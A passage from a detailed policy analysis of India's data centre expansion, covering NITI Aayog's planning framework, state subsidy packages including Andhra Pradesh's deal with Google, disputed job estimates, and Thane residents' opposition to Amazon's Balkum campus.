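Gupta reports that the Hub also wants the state's water, drinking water, irrigation, agriculture, urban development and industry authorities to sign an agreement before approval. The agreement would cover how much water each user gets, which users are protected, how long each permit lasts, who builds the pipes and what happens in a drought. The drought rules may prove the most useful part, because if the authorities wait until a drought to settle them, they will have to choose between a data centre already in operation and the farmers around it.

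Where water is already scarce, states could require independent checks on the developer's water sources, certified meters, regular reports, rainwater harvesting, and on-site treatment and storage. Where no more fresh water is available in a basin, the Hub tells states to "require desalinated water where feasible" and not to let the project strain existing supplies further.

Desalination is realistic in coastal cities such as Mumbai, Chennai and Visakhapatnam, but Bengaluru is far inland. Mohit Kapoor, a sustainability adviser to a steel manufacturers' association, told Gupta that Devanahalli, on the city's northern edge, has no year-round water source and that groundwater extraction there has reached an estimated 169% of the permissible level. If the state followed the Hub's advice, a developer in Devanahalli would have to use treated wastewater, choose a cooling system that needs almost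 no water, or build elsewhere. Yet Karandikar named Bengaluru among the cities where data centres could expand if states make land, electricity and water available, according to Mint's *India's data centres may consume up to 2% of electricity*.

### Siting: ready zones and red zones

At present, the price and availability of land largely determine where developers build. The Hub proposes that states choose and prepare suitable zones before developers apply for sites in them. In each zone, officials would verify who owns the land and what the law allows on it, check the grid, water supply and fibre-optic links, and estimate how long clearances will take.

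States would prefer zones with plenty of renewable energy if this avoids carrying power over long distances. According to the wording Raj quotes, this preference applies only "among otherwise suitable sites". Much of India's best solar land is dry, and a district with no water for cooling would not qualify, however sunny it is.

States would also mark red zones, where they would restrict development because of natural hazards, water stress, land conflicts or inadequate infrastructure. The Hub wants them to consider future risks from floods, cyclones, heat, earthquakes and the sea, "not only current hazard maps". Future risks matter because the buildings may stand for decades, many of them in coastal cities. But the zones would restrict development, not forbid it, and a state that badly wants a project can draw the zone to exclude its site.

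Each site should have room for 10 to 15 years of expansion in land, electricity, water, fibre and clearances. Data centre companies often build in phases, and a site that suits the first 100 MW may not suit the next 400. Several projects that each pass a separate check can also exhaust the same substation or aquifer, so the Hub wants states to plan for whole campuses and corridors. However, if a state reserves grid capacity and water for a data centre's third phase, a factory that could use them now has to go without.

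Large campuses would need a community impact assessment covering water, traffic, emissions, noise, waste and local employment. Gupta also lists drainage, land use and access for emergency vehicles, and reports that the Hub recommends consultation and a way for residents to raise grievances. The protests in Thane and Visakhapatnam were about similar issues. The accounts give no size threshold for a "large" campus, and Outlook India describes the assessment only as "proportionate". They also do not explain what a state should do if the assessment is unfavourable or most residents object.

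Developers would also plan for the end of a data centre's life, including what happens to old servers, batteries and diesel equipment and how to dismantle the site.

### Economic value: what the state gets for its money

The Hub would have states calculate a project's net contribution instead of the total investment they like to announce. Officials would put a figure on each form of help, including cheap land, new roads and pipes, waived duties, discounted utilities and capital grants. They would compare the total with what the project brings in taxes, jobs, training, research and purchases from local firms.

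They would also compare like with like. The Hub separates passive businesses, such as colocation companies and developers of "powered shells" (buildings with electricity but no computers), from active ones, such as cloud services, GPU rental and managed hosting. The distinction greatly affects headline investment. Nageswaran and Poojari cite an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing hardware, which has an economic life of around six years. By that estimate, a company that fills its own building with chips would announce about three times as much investment as a colocation company that builds an identical one and has its tenants supply the chips, though both would provide about the same amount of work for the state's builders and electricians.

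An active business may bring skilled work and computing power that local firms can use, but it isn't necessarily the better one for a state. A state that subsidised a fixed percentage of total investment would be paying mostly towards hardware, much of which companies buy abroad.

The Hub wants states to pay incentives in stages, as the company meets targets for opening on time, using renewable energy, limiting its PUE and WUE, hiring people and buying Indian equipment. The company would have to report its progress, and the state could suspend payments if the company fell behind. Suspension works well for annual payments such as a refund of electricity duty, but less well for discounted land, which the company receives at the start. The press accounts mention suspending support but not recovering it.

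Employment targets need particular care because data centres employ few people once they are running. Nageswaran and Poojari cite a 2024 finding by the Virginia legislature's audit commission that a typical data centre there has around 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. A state that wants thousands of jobs would have to look for them in construction and among suppliers. Karandikar put more weight on technology at the launch, calling for more domestic research, closer links between industry and universities, and a larger role for Indian companies in supplying data centres, according to EdexLive.

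### Governance: one window and a central audit

The fifth pillar includes a digital single window, which developers have long asked for, where they could apply for every approval and follow its progress, with time limits. Each state would publish a table of the permissions a project needs, showing the authority responsible, the documents, the fees, the usual processing time, the official to approach if an application stalls, and which approvals must come before others. This could save a lot of time for a company that needs up to 30 clearances.

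The Hub would similarly hold officials to account. For every gap in readiness, such as a missing substation, the state would name a body responsible for closing it and set a completion date. Monitoring would continue after the data centre opens, when officials could compare its energy and water efficiency with what the developer promised.

NITI Aayog also proposes a centralised audit, led by MeitY, to check periodically whether operators are keeping their commitments. An operator would probably find it harder to influence a central ministry than a state government that has staked its reputation on the project. MeitY is not neutral, though, because it has been trying to attract data centres since 2020. Most of the commitments would also be made to states and concern matters MeitY does not control, such as water and electricity. It is unclear from the accounts how often MeitY would audit, whether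 it would publish the results, or what would happen if an operator broke its commitments.

### "Not more regulation, but better decisions"

States do not have to adopt the framework. Ghosh told The Indian Express that the objective was "not more regulation, but better decisions", along with smarter incentives and faster, more predictable projects. In an interview that The Tribune carried, she said the framework's common criteria would help states think beyond "today's investment" to how long a project can last and what it adds to the local economy.

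She argues that careful planning will bring India more data centres. She cited a forecast that the world's data centres could need 90 GW within three to four years. Available supply falls around 50 GW short of that demand, she said, or around 20 GW short with renewable energy included. A country with clean power ready could therefore capture a large part of the business. If states approve projects first and discover shortages later, investors will be left with data centres they can't power. NITI Aayog wants states to compete more on how ready they are than on the size of the investments they announce.

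Evidence from the United States lends some support to this approach. A Hindustan Times commentary published days after the launch, *Is India's data centre boom at a crossroads?*, cites a Bloomberg report that up to half of all planned US data centre projects are at risk of delay or cancellation. An early approval is worth little to a company whose project then stalls. The figure does not show that earlier checks would have saved those projects, but with such checks some would have failed sooner and lost less money.

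Whether the checks speed up data centre projects in India will depend largely on when states do them. A state that studies the grid and water in a zone before any developer applies can use the results for every project there. If it starts only when a proposal arrives, the developer must wait for grid studies, a 30-year water balance and agreement among several departments. Smaller states may not have enough engineers and hydrologists to do the studies quickly.

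The description "not more regulation" is also true only of the framework itself. A state that followed it closely would limit a developer's electricity load, require meters and reports, and stop payments when the developer missed a target. Developers would reasonably call that regulation. A better defence is that these rules are worth having, because most of them prevent a company from using power or water it has only promised to find.

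Most published comment has asked for more restraint. Rajesh Pant, a former national cyber security coordinator, told Gupta that India must curb the data centre boom and regulate it as strictly as it protects forests. Kapoor wants developers to use closed-loop cooling and treated wastewater, and to disclose their water use whether or not a state asks. The Hub, by contrast, suggests meters and regular reports mainly for areas of high water stress. Kapoor has the better case on disclosure, since reporting costs developers little and officials can hardly draw up an accurate water balance without knowing how much water existing data centres use. He largely agrees with the Hub on location, and wants hydrology and grid studies to determine where data centres go before brokers draw site boundaries.

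In an October editorial, *Power before bytes*, the Financial Express asks for much the same things as the framework, without mentioning it. The newspaper wants the Centre and the states to map suitable locations together, consider the combined effect of neighbouring projects, consult communities and make developers pay a transparent share of the cost of infrastructure built for them. It also warns against delaying investment through "cumbersome approvals".

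Nageswaran and Poojari worry that a data centre may leave, a risk the Hub's checks do not fully address. The Hub is mainly concerned with data centres arriving before the grid is ready. Large technology companies increasingly lease their data centres, often for less time than the buildings and power lines will last, and a tenant whose chips have aged faster than expected may leave. In the 200 MW campus example, the developer's ₹120 crore would cover most of the loss on the substation. But the discom might also have signed a 25-year contract for the electricity, and would have to find another buyer or keep paying for power that nobody nearby needs.

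Nageswaran and Poojari also ask whether a data centre is the best use of scarce power and water. A state that calculates a project's net contribution will learn whether the benefits exceed the subsidies. To answer their question, it would also have to make the same calculation for a factory or irrigation scheme that could have used the same power and water.

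## The state governments' position: compete for projects with public support

State governments usually promote a data centre by the size of the investment. NITI Aayog wants them to use the project's net contribution instead. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, told a business summit in November 2026 that his state had attracted investment proposals worth ₹32.49 lakh crore (₹32.49 trillion) since June 2024 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Andhra Pradesh had offered Google public support worth up to ₹22,002 crore for its campus in Visakhapatnam. Within a year, Gujarat and Maharashtra were offering large developers some of the same support for longer periods.

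### Why states compete

A large developer can choose among several states, so a state that offers nothing may get nothing. The Andhra Pradesh High Court showed some sympathy for this argument in March 2026. Maddila Gurumoorthy, an MP from the opposition YSRCP, had challenged state policies that allow officials to allot land to technology firms for 99 paise (₹0.99) an acre. The court declined to issue interim orders and remarked that companies asked to pay market rates might go elsewhere, according to The News Minute's *YSRCP MP files PIL challenging AP govt’s low-cost land allotments*. The remark came early in the case and doesn't establish that any particular company would have left.

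A state that wins a project gains construction work and orders for local suppliers of concrete, steel and electrical equipment. Sharmila Chavaly, a former finance ministry official, expects these gains to be temporary and the permanent jobs to be few. But Chavaly (2026), in *Andhra's Data Centre Policy*, says the state also gains a better reputation among investors and a chance of attracting related firms. Her example is Slough, west of London, where about 1 GW of data centres supports roughly 14,000 jobs, including jobs at suppliers and in shops where the workers spend their wages. These data centres have also strained the local grid so much that they limit new housing.

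Nara Lokesh, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister and Naidu's son, makes a similar argument about Visakhapatnam. He says Google's project will bring a complete AI "ecosystem", starting with 5,000 jobs in a logistics park associated with the company (Kumar, 2026, *Lokesh Reveals the Master Plan Behind Google Jobs*). Visakhapatnam also has a deep-water port for heavy equipment and will have several undersea cables, which could attract other operators. However, Slough's job numbers are an optimistic guide for Visakhapatnam because Slough grew up beside one of the world's largest financial centres.

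States also expect tax revenue. When Maharashtra's cabinet approved its policy for data centre parks in 2024, it expected to collect direct and indirect taxes after the incentive period ended, according to the Free Press Journal. That period may last 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, ₹100 crore of tax collected 20 years from now is worth about ₹21 crore today.

A state can reasonably argue that some incentives cost it nothing. If it promises to refund ₹100 crore of state tax on a developer's building materials, and the developer would otherwise have built in a neighbouring state, the treasury gives up money it would never have received. The treasury loses ₹100 crore if the developer would have come anyway. But somebody has to pay for discounted electricity and capital grants in either case.

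### What the states offer

Gujarat announced its policy in July 2026 and notified it on 7 August (IANS, 2026). *Gujarat's Bets on Data Center Opportunity*, by the lawyers Dasgupta, Basu and Ambasht, summarises it clause by clause. Maharashtra amended its parks policy through a government resolution of 9 June. Power Peak Digest's *Maharashtra expands green data center park policy statewide* describes the changes. The details for Uttar Pradesh come from a draft that Financial Express' *Power, water perks redraw data-centre map as states chase AI boom* reported in July. The state approved the policy that month (CSIS, *States Weekly Newsletter*, 2026) and may have changed some terms. Andhra Pradesh negotiates tailor-made support for projects above 50 MW or ₹5,000 crore, so the table gives its package for Google, which The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025)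 took from the government order.

| State | Help with electricity | Other support | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | ₹1 off each unit and a refund of electricity duty, both for 20 years | Tax refunds; interest subsidy; 2.5% capital subsidy in the Dholera region | At least 150 MW of IT capacity; 51% green power |
| Maharashtra | ₹1 off each unit for 10 years (₹30,000 crore invested) or 20 years (₹60,000 crore) | From ₹60,000 crore, a subsidy equal to 75% of eligible investment; interest subsidy | 51% green power, previously 100% |
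| Uttar Pradesh (draft) | No electricity duty for 10 years; cheaper transmission for 25 years | 25–50% off land; 7% capital subsidy, up to ₹20 crore | State target of 50% renewable power in new centres by 2030 |
| Andhra Pradesh (Google) | ₹1 off each unit for up to 15 years, up to ₹4,800 crore | 25% off land; 10% capital subsidy; tax refunds | Investment and capacity milestones for the last five years of the power discount |

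Gujarat limits its total support for a project to 75% of eligible investment, and pays it over 20 years. Eligible investment cannot exceed either 80% of the project's cost or ₹60,000 crore. A single project could therefore receive at most ₹45,000 crore, about twice Andhra Pradesh's ceiling for Google. Few projects are likely to reach this limit. A 1 GW data centre running at 80% of capacity would receive about ₹14,000 crore from the power subsidy, and to reach the limit it would need to get the rest mainly from tax refunds.

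According to the lawyers' summary, Gujarat will pay up to a fifth of the capital cost of desalination and provide an uninterrupted water supply "up to the doorstep" of each data centre. A developer could apparently use the piped water without building a desalination plant. An analyst at the energy think tank Ember told Financial Express that Gujarat requires data centres to build their own desalination plants instead of depending on local fresh water, but the summary doesn't support this.

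Uttar Pradesh caps several of its headline subsidies in rupees, so they are less generous to large projects than they look. The 7% capital subsidy reaches its ₹20 crore cap at an investment of about ₹286 crore. The state hopes to attract ₹2 lakh crore for 2 GW, or ₹100 crore per megawatt, and at that rate the subsidy stops growing at roughly 3 MW. The reported terms include no such cap on the electricity duty exemption or the cheaper transmission, which would be worth far more to a hyperscale campus.

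Maharashtra made its policy much more generous in June. It raised the number of parks from three to 20 and allowed them anywhere in the state, not just in the Mumbai region. It also began to count tenants' investment, along with the developer's, towards the thresholds. Chips account for most of the cost of an AI campus, so a park can now qualify for 20 years of cheaper power largely because of what its tenants install. The new terms also apply to projects that already had letters of approval. Those developers had accepted the old terms, so the risk of losing them to another state is a weak reason to pay them more, unless some were about to withdraw.

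The cut in the green power requirement has a better justification. The International Bar Association attributes it to the difficulty of getting renewable power round the clock, including limits on storage and open access. But renewable energy developers told Systemiq that up to about 80% was feasible with batteries and a mix of solar and wind farms in different places. Maharashtra could have dropped the 100% rule and still required well over 51%, though at a higher cost to data centre developers.

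Karnataka's Sustainable Data Centre Policy for 2026–2031 combines a large planned expansion with tighter checks on power and water use, according to Kava and Karunakaran. It covers power and water usage effectiveness (PUE and WUE) and treated water, and provides for parks at Hoskote, Mangaluru and Mysuru. Its reported incentive of ₹20 crore equals about 15 weeks of Gujarat's discount for a 100 MW data centre. Karnataka can perhaps afford to offer less because Bengaluru has skilled workers and a mild climate that reduces cooling costs.

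### Whether the incentives change developers' minds

The states are subsidising electricity, a cost that developers care about. Energy makes up 60–70% of a data centre's operating costs, and the operators and other specialists Systemiq consulted ranked the cost and reliability of power well above land prices and fiscal incentives. Industrial customers in Andhra Pradesh pay around ₹5 to ₹7 a unit, according to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*. A discount of ₹1 a unit would therefore reduce the power bill by 14–20%, and total operating costs by roughly 9–14%.

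When several states offer the same financial support, however, it no longer gives any of them an advantage. A director at the ratings agency Crisil told Financial Express that such benefits are becoming "baseline expectations". Ember's analyst, Neshwin Rodrigues, said that no state leads on every factor, and that Navi Mumbai, next to Mumbai, leads on undersea cables. He also said that the cross-subsidy surcharge on renewable power bought through open access can cost more than a waiver of electricity duty saves. A state could therefore spend a lot on a waiver and still lose the project to a neighbour with cheaper green power.

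Much of this competition only moves projects between states. A data centre that goes to Gujarat instead of Maharashtra adds nothing to national investment, and the developer gets a subsidy in either state. The incentives help India as a whole to the extent that they attract projects that would otherwise go to Malaysia or the Gulf, or not be built. No state seems to have published an estimate of how many such projects there are. Each state still has a reason to match the others' offers, because it could lose projects if it alone stopped offering incentives.

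### What a review of 15 states found

Only five of 15 state policies contain explicit sustainability provisions, according to a February 2026 white paper by the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW) and Systemiq. The team reviewed published research and compared the incentives and requirements in the 15 policies. They also approached more than 100 people and gathered interviews and survey responses from 24. The summary lists policymakers among the participants, but according to a footnote, the team could not consult any despite repeated efforts. The comparison of states therefore rests on the policy documents alone and cannot show how strictly officials apply them.

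The five states are Rajasthan, Odisha, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh. They differ greatly in how much they require of developers. Rajasthan requires data centres to recycle wastewater and discharge none of it, while Andhra Pradesh promotes seawater cooling on the coast. The list leaves out Maharashtra, whose parks policy required 100% green power at the time. A different definition of sustainability or choice of documents could easily have put six or seven states on the list.

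According to the white paper, most states said little about cooling water, set no standards for PUE, WUE or carbon, and paid little attention to floods, cyclones and heat. Maharashtra had slowed development in dry inland areas such as Nagpur, but had not written this into enforceable rules.

The count is also out of date, because Gujarat, Uttar Pradesh and Karnataka have all issued new policies since February. A new review would probably find more than five states with some provision. But Gujarat's 51% green power rule does not address the water gap, and Maharashtra's main environmental requirement has weakened.

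### What ₹1 a unit costs

A 100 MW data centre running at 80% of its capacity uses 80,000 units of electricity an hour, or about 700 million a year. A discount of ₹1 a unit costs ₹70 crore a year, or ₹1,400 crore over 20 years. If the data centre runs half empty for its first few years, the discount will cost less in those years.

Gujarat wants 7.5 GW of data centres. If developers built all of it and ran it at the same rate, the discount would cost about ₹5,250 crore a year. Maharashtra has 44 large projects under discussion or development, with a combined capacity of 23.8 GW, according to Financial Express. That is more than nine times India's current capacity, which the newspaper puts at about 2.5 GW, a higher estimate than most. Most of the projects will probably take many years, and some will never open. If all of them opened and qualified, the state's discount would cost nearly ₹16,700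 crore a year. The state budget may pay for such a discount, or other electricity consumers may bear some of it.

Neither state has announced an annual spending limit for the discount alone. Gujarat makes the cost more predictable by spreading each project's incentives over 20 years and carrying forward any claim above 5% of the total. Andhra Pradesh set a firmer limit in its package for Google, capping the power discount at ₹4,800 crore. A 1 GW campus at 80% load would use that up in just under seven years, before the 15 years in the order are up. Either the state expects the campus to fill slowly, or the discount will end early.

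### How many jobs the subsidy supports

A ₹1 discount would be worth about ₹70 lakh (₹7 million) a year per megawatt, so the subsidy per job depends on the number of jobs per megawatt. Official and industry estimates of that number differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because they include different jobs.

Maharashtra's 2024 jobs estimate is one of the lowest. The cabinet expected about 500 direct and 3,000 indirect jobs from its parks. Construction World's *Maharashtra to establish Green Integrated Data Centre Parks* and Realty & More report that it planned three parks at first, of at least 500 MW each. Realty & More also reports that the developer Lodha promised 6,000 direct and indirect jobs at a 2 GW park. For Google's campus, Union minister Pemmasani Chandrasekhar predicted 5,000–6,000 direct jobs and 20,000–30,000 in total, according to LatestLY. Andhra Pradesh's investment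 board used a figure of 188,220.

| Estimate | Jobs counted | Jobs per MW | ₹1 discount per job per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra cabinet, three parks | Direct | 0.3 | ₹210 lakh |
| Maharashtra cabinet, three parks | Direct and indirect | 2.3 | ₹30 lakh |
| Lodha park, Maharashtra | Direct and indirect | 3 | ₹23 lakh |
| Slough, existing data centres | Direct, indirect and from workers' spending | 14 | ₹5 lakh |
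| Pemmasani, Google campus | Direct | 5–6 | ₹12–14 lakh |
| Pemmasani, Google campus | Total | 20–30 | ₹2.3–3.5 lakh |
| Andhra Pradesh board, Google campus | Direct and indirect | 188 | ₹0.4 lakh |

The calculation applies Gujarat's and Maharashtra's rate to every row, including Slough, to make the job figures comparable. On the Maharashtra cabinet's numbers, the state would pay over ₹2 crore a year for each direct job. Counting indirect jobs as well lowers this to ₹30 lakh a year per job, which is still more than most of these workers are likely to earn, so paying them directly would be cheaper. Employment alone cannot justify the power subsidy in Maharashtra. The state would have to justify it by tax revenue or by other firms that follow the data centres.

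### Where the 188,000 jobs come from

The figure of 188,220 jobs comes from assessments by Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, and Google's own economic modelling, according to Deccan Herald. They estimated that the project would support that many direct and indirect jobs in each year from 2028 to 2032, its first five years of operation, and add an average of ₹10,518 crore a year to Andhra Pradesh's economic output over the same period. The newspaper calls the assessments independent, which is hard to accept for Google's modelling because the company is seeking the subsidy.

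NewsMeter's *‘AI City Vizag’* adds that the jobs are in construction, data centre operations, engineering, information technology and supply chains. They include temporary building work and jobs at other companies. A project can also "support" a job without creating it. The total may include an electrician who would otherwise have worked on a factory, in which case the state has no more electricians at work than before.

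Dividing the extra output by the number of jobs gives about ₹5.6 lakh per job per year, which has to cover profits and wear on expensive machines as well as wages. Google's own engineers would produce far more than that, so most of the 188,220 must be ordinary jobs elsewhere in the economy. The total is also 13 times as many jobs per megawatt as in Slough, where the figure already includes jobs supported by suppliers and workers' spending. Lower wages in India could explain part of the gap, since the same money employs more people, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

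Pemmasani's estimate makes the investment board's even harder to believe. He belongs to Naidu's party and had good reason to praise the project, yet his total is between a sixth and a ninth of the board's. He was also describing a larger investment, $15 billion over five years, than the roughly $10 billion the board approved.

The opposition gives a far lower figure. Gudivada Amarnath, a former state minister from YSRCP, claims that the agreement itself shows only about 200 jobs and contains no binding promise on employment, according to *Vizag Data Centre* in Sakshi Post, which is aligned with his party. His figure is plausible if it covers only the operating company's permanent employees and leaves out construction workers and suppliers. A typical data centre in Virginia has about 50 full-time workers, and a 1 GW campus would have several buildings.

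Amarnath's party has also made large promises. He said its earlier agreement with the Adani Group for a 300 MW data centre would have created about 25,000 jobs. Many of these would have come from the IT development centre and skills university included in the plan. Offices and logistics parks like the one Lokesh now cites employ far more people than data centres do. The evidence points to between a few hundred and a few thousand permanent jobs at the data centre itself.

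### What Andhra Pradesh promised Google

The government order is for Raiden Infotech, a Google company, and covers more than 1,000 MW of data centres costing ₹87,520 crore. The ceiling on state support is ₹22,002 crore, which is about a quarter of that investment, or about ₹22 crore per megawatt. Google has since put the whole project at $15 billion, which would make the ceiling about a sixth of the total. The support would be provided over many years, and the state could end up spending less than the ceiling. If the full amount were spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 8%, it would be worth about ₹12,600 crore today.

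Three kinds of support have their own limits within this total: ₹4,800 crore for the power discount, ₹2,129 crore for the capital subsidy on plant and machinery, and ₹3,990 crore for refunds of the state's share of the goods and services tax (GST) on construction and leasing. Together they make up about half of the ceiling. The other half, about ₹11,000 crore, has to cover cheaper land and water, stamp duty, and waivers of electricity duty, transmission charges and the cross-subsidy surcharge on renewable power. Land is probably a small part of it. Even at ₹10 crore an acre, a 25% discount on 480 acres would come to ₹1,200 crore. The electricity waivers may therefore be worth more than the ₹1 power discount, which gets most of the attention. Separately, the state has given Google a licence to distribute electricity to its own campus.

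Priyank Kharge, Karnataka's IT minister, asked in October 2025 whether any state could afford ₹22,000 crore, and noted that Andhra Pradesh's liabilities were close to ₹10 lakh crore. Lokesh did not answer the question, replying that some neighbours were "already feeling the burn". An Andhra Pradesh official told The News Minute that the concessions were standard. Other states did offer the same types of support, such as discounted land and waived electricity duty, but they gave much less. Karnataka offered 10% off at most 10 acres outside Bengaluru, and capped its help with green power tariffs at ₹1.25 crore. Google's discount would be worth more than that cap every day once the campus was running at 80% of 1 GW.

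Whether Andhra Pradesh gets its money back depends mostly on whether Google would have come without the package. If Google would have come anyway, the package costs the state the full ₹22,002 crore, or about ₹1,470 crore a year over 15 years. To recover that, the state would have to collect in tax 14% of the ₹10,518 crore of extra annual output that Google and Access Partnership predict. Indian states usually collect 5–8% of their output in their own taxes, so Andhra Pradesh would lose money even if the prediction were correct.

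If Google would have gone elsewhere without the incentives, the refunded and waived taxes cost the state nothing. The main expense is then the power discount and the capital subsidy, which together come to at most ₹6,929 crore. To recover ₹460 crore a year, the state would have to collect 4.4% of the extra output, slightly less than states usually do. The land and water discounts would add to the cost, as would the waived transmission charges if the state had to cover them.

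A data centre also brings its host state less tax than most businesses of the same size. GST on a service generally goes to the state where the customer is, and exports are free of it. Cloud services sold from Visakhapatnam to a bank in Mumbai or a retailer in Germany would therefore earn Andhra Pradesh little or no GST. The Union government's tax holiday encourages this kind of foreign business. Income tax goes to the Union government, which distributes the states' share by a formula, so little of it would return to the host state. That leaves electricity duty, stamp duty and GST on construction as the host's most dependable revenue from a data centre, and Andhra Pradesh has agreed to waive or refund all three.

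On this evidence, the package is more likely to lose money than to pay for itself unless many other companies follow Google. The state could settle much of the dispute by publishing documents it already has. The signed agreement would show whether Amarnath is right about the 200 jobs and whether the state can recover its support if Google falls short. The assumptions in the Access Partnership model would show how many of the 188,220 jobs are temporary and how many depend on firms that have not yet decided to come. Records of the negotiations, including any rival offers, would be the best evidence of whether Google needed ₹22,002 crore to choose Visakhapatnam.

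Andhra Pradesh has been more specific with other companies. Its order allotting 27 acres in Visakhapatnam to the property firm Raheja for 99 paise an acre required the company to create 15,000 jobs. Gurumoorthy has petitioned the High Court to require enforceable targets of this kind, with penalties, in future allotments. The state could also report each year what it has paid Google under each heading and how many people work at the campus, with contractors counted separately. Naidu expects the data centre to open in August 2028, so the first useful payroll figures could come in 2029.

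## Residents of Thane against Amazon's data centre near Mumbai

While states compete for data centres, residents of Thane, which adjoins Mumbai, want Amazon to build one somewhere else. The planned location is a former chemical factory site in Balkum, an area of old villages and new apartment towers. According to The Indian Express' *The rise against data centres*, local people first hoped that Amazon would replace the jobs they lost when the factory closed. Rohidas Patil, a farmer whose home is beside the boundary wall, said they learnt only in 2025 that Amazon was planning a hyperscale data centre.

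### What Amazon is building

The project's environmental impact assessment lists a power demand of 422 MW and 193 backup diesel generators. At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4, that would run about 300 MW of computers, equal to two-fifths of the capacity Knight Frank counted in the whole Mumbai region at the end of 2025.

Press reports put the site at 53 to 58 acres. Residents who cite the assessment say it covers nearly 55 acres, according to NDTV. This is consistent with the 54 acres that Amazon bought from the developer Kalpataru in late 2022 for ₹1,870 crore. Baxtel's industry database entry, *Amazon*, lists the purchase and forecasts that the site will open in 2027 and expand through 2028. Estimates of the investment range from ₹45,000 crore to ₹47,000 crore.

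At least eight schools and hospitals are nearby. Lodha Luxuria, a complex of around 3,000 flats, shares a wall with the site.

### From a letter to a state committee

The campaign's main organiser is Wake Up Thanekar ("Thanekar" means a person from Thane). Its founders describe it as non-partisan and complain more broadly that the Thane Municipal Corporation, the city government, pursues big projects without telling the public (Dodmani, 2026, *'We Are Genuinely Working to Raise Issues...'*). The group wrote to Amazon in June 2026 and at first received only a public statement.

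The same month, Jitendra Awhad, a state legislator from the opposition party NCP (SP), said that a city short of 30 million litres of water a day could not spare 12 million for a data centre, according to PSU Watch's *NCP (SP) opposes data centre project in Thane*. On 25 June Maharashtra's industries minister, Uday Samant, promised a committee on the effects of data centres and said he would ask the nuclear scientist Anil Kakodkar to chair it (Prokerala's *Maharashtra plans expert panel to assess environmental impact of data centres* (2026)).

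Naresh Mhaske, Thane's MP, asked the corporation to suspend the project. He alleged that workers had cut down more trees than the permit allowed, and demanded an independent expert review followed by a public hearing. Mhaske's party, Shiv Sena, belongs to the state's ruling coalition.

Residents met Amazon officials, with the municipal commissioner, Saurabh Rao, present, shortly before their largest reported protest on 18 July, when hundreds of people formed a silent human chain at the site. Wake Up Thanekar also gave the authorities a five-page document with 22 questions and 10 submissions. By then Amazon had published a list of "myth-busters", according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Defends Balkum Hyperscale Data Centre As Thanekars Demand Its Relocation* (2026).

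On 15 October, the day after Prasada announced the national policy, the NCP (SP) politician Manoj Pradhan launched posters that stretched the arrow in Amazon's logo to point "Out of Thane". A week later Aaditya Thackeray, an opposition legislator from Shiv Sena (UBT), asked Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis to pause the project until Kakodkar's committee reported. He also wanted local organisations to have seats on the 17-member committee, according to The Indian Express' *Water, power, heat*. Hindustan Times' *Aaditya demands stay on Thane data centre* links the committee's creation to a recent protest that Thackeray had joined. The protest may have sped up its creation, but Samant had already announced plans for the committee in June.

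The committee has three months from its formal appointment to report on water, electricity, heat, noise and residents' daily lives. Fadnavis defended data centres before it had reported. In late October he said the state was preparing answers to frequently asked questions because "we have to try to educate people", according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Preparing FAQs On Data Centres, Educating People On Their Benefits*. By early December the state had apparently neither halted the project nor published a report from the committee.

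### Why Balkum?

Most of the campaigners say they accept data centres but object to this location. "We are not against development of AI centres," said Jatin Kothare, a social worker associated with Wake Up Thanekar. Pradhan has said much the same. Thackeray asked why Amazon could not move to one of the state's industrial estates, in an area meant for highly polluting industries.

An unnamed official in the Mumbai region supported part of the residents' case, telling The Indian Express that most data centres in Mumbai and Navi Mumbai are in existing industrial complexes with hardly any homes around them, and that the Thane project would need "extra precautions". One such site, in an industrial area of Navi Mumbai, belongs to Amanthin Info Parks. The company's *Six Monthly Compliance Report* (2026) gives the plot's area as 39,980 square metres, which is less than a fifth of the size of Amazon's.

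Amazon can fairly point out that its land was industrial before many of the towers went up. But the site's history also supports the residents' case, since the chemical factory closed over health concerns. Amazon's published reply to the campaign does not explain why the company needs to be in Balkum. The land cost only about 4% of the lowest estimate for the project, and Amazon could resell it, though moving would require new approvals and a new substation, and would delay the project, perhaps by several years.

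Noise, exhaust and heat weaken with distance, so they would matter much less if the data centre moved to an industrial estate. But a campus in Navi Mumbai would still use as much electricity from the same regional grid.

### Noise

The residents' online petition, *Save Thane from Amazon Data Centre*, warns of a continuous hum that may reach 90 decibels. It gives no source for the figure and no distance from the equipment at which it applies. Distance matters greatly because, in the open, sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 90 decibels at one metre becomes about 50 at 100 metres. A hundred such machines would raise that to 70. Residents are therefore unlikely to hear 90 decibels at home, but a large cooling plant without good soundproofing could easily keep them awake.

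Amazon promises sound-dampening materials, enclosures, mufflers and careful placement of equipment, and says it will comply with India's noise rules of 2000. These measures can work well. How much protection the legal limits offer depends on how the authorities classify the area:

| Type of area | Daytime limit | Night limit (10 pm to 6 am) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 75 decibels | 70 decibels |
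| Commercial | 65 decibels | 55 decibels |
| Residential | 55 decibels | 45 decibels |
| Silence zone, such as around a hospital or school | 50 decibels | 40 decibels |

Amazon does not say which noise limits it expects to meet. The industrial limit at night is 25 decibels above the residential one, which most people would hear as more than five times as loud. The limits also use a scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a hum can comply and still disturb sleep. Hindustan Times' *Amazon is building a data centre* reports that neighbours of data centres elsewhere often complain of a low-frequency hum, although research on the subject is limited.

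Amazon plans to address concerns about water use with air-cooled chillers. Residents would benefit from the water saved, but the chillers make noise harder to control. They remove heat by blowing large volumes of outdoor air over coils, usually with big fans outside the building, and residents would live beside those fans.

Neither Amazon's reply nor the press coverage of the environmental assessment gives a predicted noise level at the nearest homes. Amazon has 16 data centres in the Mumbai area, according to leaked records described in SourceMaterial's *'Dirty Energy Empire'*. It could give Balkum's residents night-time noise readings from the boundaries of those sites, which would be better evidence than a promise to obey the law.

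### Diesel generators

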